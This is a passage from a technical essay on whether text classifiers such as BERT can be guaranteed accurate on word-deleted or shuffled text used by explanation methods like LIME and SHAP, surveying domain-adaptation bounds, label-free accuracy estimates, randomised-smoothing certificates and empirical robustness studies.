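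A more realistic classifier's output might go from 0.05 to 0.95 when an embedding moves by 10. Its K is then at least 0.09, so the bound allows the error to rise by 74 points after one sentence is deleted. The actual rise may be far smaller, because K describes the steepest change anywhere, and most deletions may move embeddings in directions that hardly affect the output. The calculation applies only to classifiers built on BERT's original embeddings, which are what Rychener and colleagues measured.

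Labels are also a problem for the bound. In *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, a separate term for the labelling rule disappears if the correct labels vary as smoothly as the classifier does. For K = 0.012, the embeddings of "The food was good" and "The food was not good" would have to be at least 82 apart, and BERT probably can't separate them that far.

When altered texts inherit the labels of their originals, an easier guarantee applies, which needs neither K nor an embedding. If the classifier was right about the original and its prediction does not change, it is also right about the altered text. The error on altered texts is therefore at most the error on the originals plus the share of altered texts on which the prediction changes. With 95% accuracy on the originals and changed predictions on 8% of the altered texts, accuracy on the altered texts is at least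 87%. Computing this bound requires no new labels. But the guarantee is strongest when deleting words rarely changes the prediction, even in cases where the prediction should change.

### When altered texts are never much more probable than natural ones

All the bounds so far add something to the error. Another approach multiplies it. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, write the error on new data as a weighted average over the old data. If both collections share one labelling rule, this gives

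error on altered text = sum over all texts x of [Q(x) / P(x)] × P(x) × wrong(x),

where wrong(x) is 1 if the classifier is wrong about x and 0 otherwise. If no altered text is more than B times as probable under Q as under P, replacing every ratio by B can only increase the sum, so

error on altered text ≤ B × error on natural text.

If no text is more than B times as likely among the altered texts as among natural texts, the classifier's error on altered text is at most B times its error on natural text. For an accurate classifier, this can be a much better guarantee than the simplest bound, which adds the total variation distance to the natural error. With B = 2, a natural error of 5% becomes at most 10%. The total variation distance can then be as large as 0.5, so the simplest bound would allow an error of 55%. A classifier that makes no mistakes on natural text also makes none on altered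 text, for any finite B.

B is infinite if even one altered text could never occur naturally, but the bound can be adjusted to allow for such texts. If the ratio exceeds B for only a share u of the altered texts, the error on altered texts is at most B × (error on natural text) + u. For example, if the error on natural text is 5% and the ratio is at most 2 for nine tenths of the altered texts, the error on altered texts is at most 2 × 5% + 10% = 20%.

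A result by Yishay Mansour and colleagues, included in the survey by Redko and colleagues, instead uses averages of the ratio Q(x)/P(x). In one simple version, the error on the altered texts is at most √(D × error on natural text), where D is the average of the ratio over the altered texts. If D = 2 and the error on natural text is 5%, this limit is 32%, so the weaker condition gives a much weaker guarantee.

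Neither B nor D is easy to find. Few long texts occur twice, so counting cannot estimate a particular text's probability, and language models estimate it only roughly. Redko and colleagues conclude from another theorem that useful estimates of such ratios can require impractically large samples.

B can be large even if every altered text is a common natural one. If a source produces only "Great food!", which makes up 1% of natural reviews, B is 100 because the source produces that text 100 times as often as it occurs naturally. A classifier with 95% accuracy on natural reviews could then misclassify every text from that source.

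### What a guarantee for many texts says about one

None of the bounds above is useful for the neighbourhood of a single text. Keeping or deleting each sentence of a five-sentence passage gives 32 versions. These are at a distance of almost 1 from natural text, so the simplest bound allows an error of 100%.

The ratio bound does no better. Q gives the neighbourhood probability 1, so P must give it at least 1/B. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of natural texts, B must be below 10 to guarantee an error rate below 50% under Q. The 32 versions would then have to make up more than a tenth of all natural texts. Without such a guarantee, a classifier could be right about 95% of natural texts and wrong about all 32 versions.

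A guarantee about accuracy on altered texts pooled from many originals also limits how many of those originals can have neighbourhoods with a high error. If each original contributes equally, the pooled error is the average of the errors on the individual neighbourhoods. The share of originals whose neighbourhood has an error of t or more is therefore at most the pooled error divided by t. If the pooled error is 5%, at most 10% of the originals can have a neighbourhood on which the classifier is wrong at least half of the time, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 5%. If the pooled error is 19%, as the simplest bound allowed for sentence deletion, up to 38% of the originals could have such neighbourhoods.

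Such a guarantee covers a text chosen at random, but the predictions people want explained are not a random sample. People are more likely to ask about a surprising prediction or an unusual text, and the bad neighbourhoods may be concentrated among these. If a company explains only 1% of its classifier's predictions, all of them could be for texts in the 10% with bad neighbourhoods.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

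Because these worst-case bounds guarantee so little, one might instead estimate the accuracy on altered text from the classifier's outputs, but no single method of doing this works for every kind of shift. This follows from a result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). Suppose one knows everything about the natural texts and their labels, and the exact probability of every altered text. One can then determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the altered texts only if this knowledge, together with one's assumptions about the alteration, fixes the probability of each label for every altered text. Finding the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

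Suppose half of all natural reviews are positive, and "great" appears in 60% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. A classifier that predicts "positive" when the word is present and "negative" otherwise is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that 28% of altered reviews contain "great", compared with 40% of natural ones. If we record only whether each review contains "great", at least three explanations for this drop fit the figures.

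| What happened | Accuracy on the altered reviews |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift: "great" is rarer but indicates the same thing as before | 69% |
| Label shift: only 20% of the reviews are now positive, but each kind is written as before | 76% |
| Random deletion: "great" disappears from 30% of the reviews that had it, and each review inherits its label | 64% |

The altered inputs and the classifier's predictions look the same in all three cases. Someone who knows how the texts were made can rule out some accounts, but only by adding an assumption that isn't in the data.

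Under covariate shift, one can estimate a classifier's accuracy on altered texts by reweighting its mistakes on natural text by the ratio Q(x)/P(x). But Garg and colleagues point out that covariate shift requires both that labels stay the same and that every altered text could also occur naturally. Word deletion breaks the second condition. If no natural review ever reads "food was", one cannot learn its correct label from natural reviews, and computing the ratio would require dividing by zero. The same problem arises in practice if the probability is tiny instead of zero, because no sample of realistic size would contain the text.

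The possible loss of accuracy depends on how many altered texts have no natural counterpart. If 90% have none and the classifier classifies 95% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy on the altered texts could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%. Narrowing that range requires labeling altered texts or making an assumption about them.

Garg and colleagues make such an assumption in a method called Average Thresholded Confidence, where confidence is the classifier's highest output for a text. (A variant uses a measure of how spread out the outputs are.) It works in three steps:

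1. On labelled natural texts, find the threshold at which the share of texts with lower confidence equals the share of wrong predictions. If 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, the threshold lies just above the 50 lowest confidences. Say it is 0.7.
2. Run the classifier on unlabelled texts from the new source.
3. Take the share with confidence above the threshold as the estimated accuracy. If 300 of 1,000 new texts fall below 0.7, the estimate is 70%.

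Tests of the method used two collections of text, Amazon reviews and online comments, and a classifier based on DistilBERT. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for three methods, all using calibrated outputs.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two training runs | 17.9 | 16.7 |

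The third method trains the same classifier twice with different random seeds and uses the rate at which the two runs disagree as an estimate of the error rate. Its failure shows that agreement between runs is poor evidence that their predictions are right. Both runs started from the same language model and probably shared many mistakes. The same concern applies to comparing training runs on fragments.

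The threshold method did well on Amazon reviews, but these were whole texts written by people. It did worse on images of subtypes missing from training, such as new breeds or models of a familiar category, where its average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset. Fragments may be more like these unfamiliar subtypes than like reviews by new customers.

The method assumes that a classifier becomes less confident when it starts making mistakes. The classifier that requires a verb violates this assumption as badly as possible. It outputs 0 for "The food nice", meaning it is completely confident that the review is negative, so the method would count this wrong prediction as correct. Feng and colleagues found real models that stayed confident after a question was cut to a single word. Garg and colleagues also describe an artificial problem with one reliable feature and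 one misleading one, where the method overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data, which removes the strongest evidence. Deleting words weakens the evidence in a text in a somewhat similar way, though the artificial problem is too simple to show how large the effect would be.

### Searching for the worst plausible labels

An estimate can be too high without any warning. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try instead to find an upper limit on the error without labels for the new data. They start from an identity. For any two labelling rules h and g, let

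Δ(h, g) = (disagreement between h and g on new data) − (disagreement between h and g on old data).

If g is the true labelling rule, each disagreement is an error, so the error on new data is the error on old data plus Δ(h, g). The true rule is unknown for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the old data and disagree with it on the new data as much as possible. If the critic's Δ is at least as large as that of the true rule, it gives a valid upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

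error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ(h, critic) + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / 2nm),

where the first two terms on the right come from samples, n is the number of old examples and m is the number of new ones. With 10,000 of each and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.027, against 4.9 for the corresponding term in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Suppose a review classifier has an error of 5%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of natural texts and 20% of altered ones. The error on altered text is then at most 5% + 18% + 2.7% = 25.7%, which guarantees an accuracy of about 74%.

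The bound improves on the older one because it applies only to the classifier in use. A critic gains little if it disagrees with h on many natural texts, so the search concentrates on labelling rules that nearly match the known labels. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the search further to linear critics that use the classifier's internal features. They report that, on a range of image datasets, the bound held "effectively 100% of the time" and stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. Methods that only estimate accuracy tended to overestimate it, by more as the true accuracy fell.

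The guarantee still depends on the assumption that the critic's Δ is at least as large as the true rule's. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. It seems reasonable for many shifts in images, but the classifier that needs a verb shows how it could fail for text. Suppose the classifier's internal features represent "The food nice" almost exactly like "The food was awful". A linear critic that agrees with the classifier on natural text must then label both negative. Because the critic doesn't disagree with the classifier on texts without a verb, the bound includes almost no extra error, even though all those predictions are wrong.

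The best critic is also hard to find. Disagreement is yes-or-no, so the usual training methods cannot maximise it directly and instead use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that existing surrogates, including the one Rosenfeld and Garg use, can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The wrong critic gives a Δ smaller than the largest possible value, so the resulting limit on the error may be too low. Their own surrogate does not have this flaw. In tests on image datasets, it found a larger Δ than existing surrogates in almost 80% of the scenarios. A larger Δ makes the bound safer but lowers the accuracy it guarantees.

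This flaw seems not to arise for a classifier with only two categories, such as positive and negative. Disagreeing with "positive" then means predicting "negative", and Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate reduces to the ordinary training loss with the label reversed. With unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, minimising this loss makes the critic disagree with the classifier exactly on the texts that are more probable under the new distribution than under the old one, which also maximises Δ. This is not guaranteed if the critic is restricted to linear rules.

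## Guarantees for altered text that is out-of-distribution

Rychener and colleagues hold that nothing guarantees a classifier's accuracy on altered text unless the text stays in-distribution. If they mean that high accuracy on held-out texts doesn't guarantee accuracy on other texts, the weak bounds from domain adaptation support them. Taken literally, though, the claim is false, because people can guarantee accuracy even on text that nobody would write if they label some of it, know enough about how the classifier works, or are willing to use a different classifier. But such guarantees require effort or compromises, and the explanation may no longer be useful afterwards.

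### Labelling a sample

The simplest guarantee is a measurement. Developers can make N altered texts in the same way as the explanation method does, label them, and count how many the classifier gets right. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy on texts of this kind and â the share it gets right in the sample. Each text counts as 1 or 0, and if the texts are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

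P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ if N is at least log(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of five points (ε = 0.05) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 labelled texts are enough.

This calculation doesn't depend on natural text, so the number would still be 738 even if the altered texts were at a total variation distance of 1 from the training data. That number is somewhat higher than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality holds even in the worst case. The usual normal approximation gives 385. If the classifier makes no mistakes, 59 texts are enough to show an accuracy of at least 95%, since a less accurate classifier would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time.

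The result covers only the sampling scheme that produced the texts. Suppose developers take 738 random reviews, delete words from each as LIME does, and find that the classifier gets 90% of the results right. They can then be fairly confident that its accuracy on LIME's altered texts, pooled over all reviews, is between 85% and 95%. But individual reviews can have much worse neighbourhoods than the pooled figure suggests, so a guarantee for one particular review needs a new sample from its own neighbourhood. This could mean 738 labels for a single explanation. (A passage of five sentences has only 32 versions under sentence deletion, so there someone could label them all.)

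The result also doesn't apply to other deletion rates. LIME mixes all rates, and a classifier with 90% accuracy overall could have 99% accuracy on texts missing less than half of their words and 81% on texts missing more. Measuring accuracy separately at ten rates, with 95% confidence that all ten results are within five points of the true values, requires 1,199 texts per rate, or nearly 12,000 labels. LIME's regression also gives more weight to nearly complete texts, so developers who want an accuracy estimate that reflects the regression should sample texts in proportion to those weights.

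The amount of work this takes depends on the labelling rule. With inherited labels, 738 texts take only a few minutes of computing, but some of those labels are wrong for the altered text. Having three people label each text would require 2,214 judgements, and some texts would still have no clear label.

### Invariance by construction

A classifier's accuracy on altered texts can sometimes be guaranteed without testing it on a sample of them. For example, a bag-of-words classifier ignores word order, so its prediction for a review doesn't change when the words are shuffled. If the shuffled reviews also keep their original labels, the classifier is exactly as accurate on them as on the originals, however unusual the shuffled text is.

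Such a guarantee reduces accuracy on natural text. A customer might write either "The food was good, not bad" or "The food was bad, not good". These reviews contain the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier must give them the same label and get one wrong.

This kind of guarantee is also of limited use for LIME and SHAP, which delete words instead of shuffling them, because it covers only deletions that don't affect the classifier's prediction, and these methods are mostly used to find deletions that do. For example, if a classifier gives "the" no weight, deleting every "the" won't change its prediction, and LIME will correctly give the word a coefficient of zero. But a classifier can't ignore all words this way and still be useful. If deleting a single word never changed the prediction, every text would get the same label as the empty text, since any text can be emptied one word at a time.

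### Certificates from random deletion

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction cannot change under a stated set of alterations. Researchers developed certificates as a defence against adversarial attacks, but the proofs do not depend on anyone's intentions, so they also apply to alterations made for an explanation. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain them with randomised smoothing, which works as follows when the deletions are of words:

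1. Make many copies of the text and delete each word in each copy with a fixed probability p, such as 0.9.
2. Run an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, on every copy.
3. Predict the label that wins the most votes. Call its share of the votes μ.
4. Calculate from μ and p how many edits the prediction must survive.

The last step is easiest to follow for two categories and an edit that replaces r words. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of those words. What remains is then a fragment of the unedited text, and it is just as likely to arise from the original as from the edited version. The edit can affect votes only in the other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − pʳ. Even if all the votes in those cases went to the other label, the predicted label would keep a share of at least μ − (1 − pʳ). It stays in the majority as long as

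pʳ > 1.5 − μ.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements.

If the edits can only be deletions, as in LIME, the certificate is much larger. The copies of the shortened text correspond to those copies of the original from which all r words have gone, and these are a fraction pʳ of the total. At worst, every dissenting vote falls within that fraction. The prediction still survives if 1 − μ is less than half of pʳ. For p = 0.9, the two conditions give these limits:

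| Share of votes for the predicted label | Any edits | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 words | 8 words |
| 95% | 5 words | 21 words |
| 99% | 6 words | 37 words |

For a text of 40 different words, LIME is equally likely to delete any number from 1 to 40. A certificate for 21 deletions therefore covers slightly more than half of the altered texts. If the classifier labelled the original correctly and the deletions don't change the correct label, it also labels all of those altered texts correctly. None of the bounds from domain adaptation could guarantee this much about the neighbourhood of a single text.

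The vote share is estimated from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. But the proof makes no assumption about how the base classifier treats fragments. If the classifier labels them erratically, the votes split and the certificate shrinks to nothing, so the user can see that there is no guarantee.

Ordinary classifiers generally perform poorly under smoothing, so Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on texts with random deletions. The theorem does not require fragments to be in-distribution, but getting a useful certificate usually involves retraining that makes them so, which weakens the counterexample somewhat. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, so the proof establishes nothing about an existing BERT classifier that someone wants to explain.

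### How large the certificates are

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certificate covers a given number of edits. Huang and colleagues emphasise a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits, but their inputs were computer programs, which they sorted into harmless and malicious, and each edit changed a single byte. When they deleted 99.5% of the bytes, the median certificate covered 137 edits, only about 0.06% of a file. With that much deletion, accuracy on unaltered files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing.

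Certificates for text cover far fewer edits. RanMASK, which Jiehang Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces random words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. According to *MaskPure* (2024), it reached 96.2% accuracy on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, when it masked 40% of the words. At that rate, more than half of the articles were guaranteed to keep the correct label after one word changed, but not after two. Masking 90% of the words raised the number of changes covered from one to five and lowered accuracy to 91.1%. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to search rankings and gives the intuition for masking so much of a text. If an attacker has altered only a few words, masking is unlikely to leave all of them visible.

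*CERT-ED* (2024) adapted the deletion method to text and to more than two categories. The most recent of these results on text classification is *AdaptDel*, in which Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of the words in longer texts. The deletion rate for a text of n words is 1 − k/n, so about k words remain at any length, except that short texts have a minimum rate. They tested this with RoBERTa on restaurant and business reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news, using 1,000 copies of each text to make the prediction and 4,000 to certify it. The average certificate covered over 50% more edits than with RanMASK and *CERT-ED*, while accuracy on unaltered texts was at most two points lower.

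They also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only about five more word replacements. Each additional replacement can fall at many positions and use any of tens of thousands of words, so it multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

### Certifying accuracy across a whole shift

Smoothing can also guarantee average accuracy when some texts change a lot and others hardly at all. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) measures such shifts by the Wasserstein distance, because the total variation distance can be 1 no matter how small the change is.

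Their classifier receives one random variation of each input and takes no vote. Suppose that for two inputs a distance r apart, the distributions of random variations differ by at most ψ(r) in total variation. The classifier's chance of being right can then differ by at most ψ(r) between the two, provided the correct label is the same. If ψ is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly, averaging over all pairs gives

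|accuracy on original inputs − accuracy on shifted inputs| ≤ ψ(W₁).

The bound requires each shifted input to keep its original label. It does not require the network itself to be smooth, because all the smoothness comes from the random variation. The earlier Wasserstein bound required an implausibly smooth classifier.

Kumar and colleagues tested their method only on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with shifts such as changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. In one case they gave the classifier a single colour channel chosen at random, and the certified accuracy stayed at 87.1% however large the colour shift was. Here, too, the invariance is by construction, because the input is randomised. Shuffling the words of every text before giving it to BERT would similarly guarantee the same accuracy on any reordering of the words.

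The theorem is not limited to images, so it can also be applied to deleted words. If the random variation deletes each word with probability p, then ψ(r) = 1 − pʳ for texts that differ by r deletions. With p = 0.9, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points if the alteration removes one word on average, 41 points if it removes five, and 94 points if it removes 27, roughly the number in one sentence of a Wikipedia passage. The accuracy before the fall is also lower, because the classifier sees only a tenth of each text. The guarantee is therefore nearly useless for the alterations that explanation methods use.

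### A fixed label is not always the right one

Larger certificates would not necessarily help. Huang and colleagues point out in *RS-Del* that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". A classifier certified on "He likes cat" against any one-word replacement must label all three sentences alike, so it must be wrong about at least one. They note that Robin Jia and colleagues (2019) and Mao Ye and colleagues (2020) avoid this by certifying classifiers only against replacing words with synonyms.

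Deletions have no equivalent restriction. "The food was not good" is one deletion away from "The food was good". If a certificate covers this deletion, the classifier must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Smoothing makes such errors likely. At a deletion rate of 0.9, the word "not" is missing from 90% of the copies, so the vote shares for the two sentences differ by at most ten percentage points, and both sentences get the same label unless the vote is close.

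A certificate that covers the deletion of "not" therefore rules out the reversal that an explanation should show. If it covered the whole neighbourhood, the predicted label would be constant, as with perfect accuracy on inherited labels, and only the vote shares would be left to explain. A certificate by itself does tell the user that no small group of words decides the prediction. This may be useful to know about a long review, but people who ask which words mattered will probably want more detail.

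### Guarantees for the explanation itself

One way around the conflict is to certify only what happens when words are added to those the explanation selected. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation stable if the classifier makes the same prediction on the selected words alone and on every larger set of words that contains them. The largest such set is the complete text, so the prediction on the selected words must match the prediction on the natural text. The prediction may still change when selected words are removed.

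Checking every addition is impossible for most texts, because a text with 30 unselected words has 2³⁰, or about a billion, ways to add them. Xue and colleagues therefore prove weaker guarantees for a smoothed classifier, which randomly keeps each word with probability λ and averages the base classifier's outputs. Adding or removing one word affects an output only if the smoothing keeps that word. Each output can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most λ. If the gap between the two highest averages is G, the prediction cannot change until at least G / 2λ words have changed.

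For example, if λ is 1/8 and the gap G on the selected words is 0.6, adding two more words is guaranteed not to change the prediction. Since G is at most 1, there is no guarantee unless λ is 1/2 or less. Strong smoothing leaves few words for the base classifier when the text is short. If an explanation selects ten words of a 40-word post and λ is 1/8, the base classifier receives one or two words at a time.

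Xue and colleagues also certify that the prediction on the complete text stays the same when a few unselected words are removed. This second limit does not depend on the explanation, because the proof covers the removal of any words, including the selected ones. A random selection would therefore get the same certificate, and the guarantee again conflicts with explanation.

Averaging over every combination of kept words would take 2ⁿ queries for n words. Xue and colleagues choose a structured set of combinations that gives the exact average with 64 queries. They used 2,000 inputs to measure certificates and accuracy, and 250 to search for additions or removals that changed a prediction. For an image classifier explained with SHAP, changing the prediction often required altering up to half of the input, far more than the certificates covered. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, though less for RoBERTa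 and a similar image model than for an older type of image classifier.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) estimate the stability rate, the share of random additions of up to r words that leave the prediction unchanged, instead of requiring that every addition do so. The method needs no smoothing, so the result applies to the classifier being explained. It also needs no labels, because it compares the classifier's predictions only with each other.

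The sample size comes from the same formula as the size of the labelled sample. Estimating the rate to within five points at 95% confidence takes 738 random additions. Jin and colleagues accept a margin of ten points at 90% confidence, which takes 150. If none of the sampled additions changes the prediction, the theorem shows only that, with the chosen confidence, at most a small share of possible additions could change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard" stability, but someone who searches for an addition that changes the prediction may still find one. The rate depends mostly on the largest additions, since there are more of them. With 30 unselected words and r = 3, about 90% of the possible additions contain exactly three words.

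In Jin and colleagues' experiments, each explanation selected the top quarter of the input. On images, selections by LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method did better than random selection. The differences between methods were less clear on 10,653 social media posts classified by RoBERTa. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ at 1/2 or above, generally raised the stability rate while reducing accuracy only slightly, but smoothing this mild is too weak to give the certificates that Xue and colleagues want.

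Stability would have helped with the imaginary classifier that needs a verb. For "The food was nice", that classifier predicts negative from "nice" alone and positive once "was" is added. The smallest stable selection is "was" and "nice" together, a better answer than LIME's, which attributed the prediction entirely to "was". But the other classifier judged the complete review "Food was nice. Four stars." by its adjective and every other version by its rating. It predicted positive for all 32 versions, so every possible selection is perfectly stable, including the word "was" alone.

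## How classifiers behave on unnatural text in practice

The bounds leave a wide gap between the best case and the worst, so researchers have to measure how classifiers behave on text unlike their training data. They have run two kinds of test. In one, they give a classifier natural text from a new source, such as film reviews after training on restaurant reviews. In the other, they shuffle or delete words, which is closer to what LIME and SHAP do. The best-known measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and concern BERT and similar models. They are out of date for the largest language models of 2026, but they describe the kind of classifier that Rychener and colleagues had in mind.

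### A hundred classifiers with the same accuracy

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

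They then tested all 100 runs on HANS, a set of constructed sentence pairs. Many of these pairs reveal whether a classifier follows the crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its own words. The rule wrongly predicts, for example, that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the runs' accuracy on five constructions where the rule fails. Guessing would give 50%.

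| Construction | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS has only two labels, so a run with 0% accuracy on swapped sentences and a run with 66% accuracy disagree on about 66% of them. Two runs typically disagree on about 7% of ordinary held-out pairs.

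Picking the run with the best held-out score would probably not help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller BERT model on a paraphrase task. Their accuracies on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but most of this came from the small size of the test set. The estimated standard deviation of the runs' true in-distribution accuracy was only 0.21 points. (For the larger BERT model it was 2.08 points, so there the choice of run does matter.)

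These results show that training can leave a classifier's behaviour on unusual text almost entirely undetermined, though they do not show directly what happens when a word is missing, because all the HANS sentences are grammatical. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that did well on the lexical-overlap part of HANS used syntax, while the others used a strategy close to a bag of words. Explanations made by deleting words suit a bag-of-words strategy better, but a developer could not tell from held-out accuracy alone which strategy the training had produced.

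D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers with similar held-out accuracy, which becomes a problem when those classifiers behave differently on other data. They distinguish this from cases where a misleading pattern in the training data causes the fault. For example, an image classifier learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The ink did predict cancer in those images, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. Relying on the word "Posting" in the newsgroup texts is a fault of this kind, and the failures on passive sentences in HANS may be another, since all 100 runs failed on them. The failures on swapped sentences look like underspecification, because some runs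 got most of those sentences right.

D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every area they examined, including computer vision, language processing and health record analysis. In their tests, arbitrary choices such as the random seed changed performance on specially designed inputs but not held-out accuracy. Someone can also deliberately build a classifier that behaves normally on whole texts and differently on altered ones, and testing it on held-out data would not reveal this.

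### Predictions that survive shuffling

By the usual measures, classifiers often do not fail badly on broken sentences, even though training leaves so much open. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, by shuffling the words of one sentence in each example. They used only examples that the classifier had first labelled correctly, with equal numbers from each category.

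Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, measured how often RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same after they altered a text, whether or not the original prediction was right. In one test, they shuffled each text so that no two neighbouring words stayed next to each other. In another, they deleted the half of the words that seemed least important to the prediction.

| Task | Correct predictions kept after shuffling (Pham and colleagues) | Predictions unchanged after shuffling (Gupta and colleagues) | Predictions unchanged after deleting half the words (Gupta and colleagues) |
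|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | – | – |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7% | – | – |
| The same, with three labels (MNLI) | – | 79.4% | 69.4% |
| The same, with three labels (SNLI) | – | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 84.8% | 82.5% |
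| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | – | – |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 33% on the two tasks with three labels and 50% on the rest. Accuracy is far above this on every task except the grammar task.

None of these figures measures accuracy on altered text, but the film review results let us calculate a range for it. RoBERTa labelled 94.0% of the original reviews correctly, and 17.5% of its predictions changed when half the words were deleted. Accuracy under the inherited label therefore fell to between 76.5%, if every change made a right answer wrong, and 88.5%, if the changes corrected all 6% of reviews that it had originally got wrong. However, Gupta and colleagues deleted the words that mattered least, while LIME deletes words at random and will often remove ones that matter more.

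Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI sentence pair, rearranging both sentences so that no word kept its place. The large RoBERTa model correctly labeled at least one shuffled version for 98.7% of the pairs, although it correctly labeled only 90.6% of the original pairs.

A program that guessed at random among three labels would score close to 100% on the measure behind the 98.7% figure, because it would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. Sinha and colleagues note that the measure approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. The average is more informative: for pairs the model had first got right, 70.7% of the shuffled versions kept the correct label on average. Some shuffled versions also corrected an original mistake. Across all pairs, accuracy on the shuffled versions is roughly 67%,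 which is about 24 points below the model's accuracy on normal sentences and about twice what guessing would achieve.

Keeping the label also doesn't show that a classifier is good. InferSent, an older and weaker network, classified only 65.8% of the original pairs correctly, but it kept the correct label on 84.2% of the shuffled versions of the pairs it got right. A bag-of-words classifier would have kept the label on all of them because it ignores word order.

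### Whether a surviving prediction is correct

The lowest accuracy in the table, 50.7% for the grammar classifiers, may reflect the best behaviour. These classifiers labelled most shuffled sentences ungrammatical, which is almost always correct. But Pham and colleagues scored them against the labels of the original sentences, half of which were grammatical, so many correct answers were counted as wrong.

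The right answer is less clear for the other tasks. Gupta and colleagues argue that their alterations leave no information about the label, so a reliable classifier should be unsure, and its predictions should match its predictions on the original texts only by chance. But RoBERTa's average confidence was 94.6% on altered MNLI pairs and 99.1% on altered film reviews, compared with 98.3% and 99.8% on the originals. Feng and colleagues had found similar confidence on questions cut to a word or two.

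People did much worse than the models on such texts. Crowd workers gave the correct label for 35% of altered sentence pairs, against 77% of the originals. However, the altered pairs covered all nine of the alterations that Gupta and colleagues tried, including some that replaced half of the words with random ones. Sinha and colleagues asked two specialists, who scored 58% and 38%, to label 200 shuffled pairs. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but Sinha and colleagues had chosen them for that reason, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage.

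Shuffled text can still carry information about the label, at least for sentiment, so the claim that shuffling leaves none is too strong. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled film reviews. It then labelled 92.0% of normal reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training. It could not have learned to do this if the shuffled reviews held no information about the label. Most readers would also guess that "thrilling film the performances are" comes from a positive review. A confident prediction can therefore be reasonable even if the words do not form a sentence.

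Scrambled text can also retain more information than it appears to. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) examines words whose letters are out of order. Scrambling can make two words indistinguishable, such as "form" and "from", but this is rare in real text, and their meanings usually differ enough for context to make clear which word it was.

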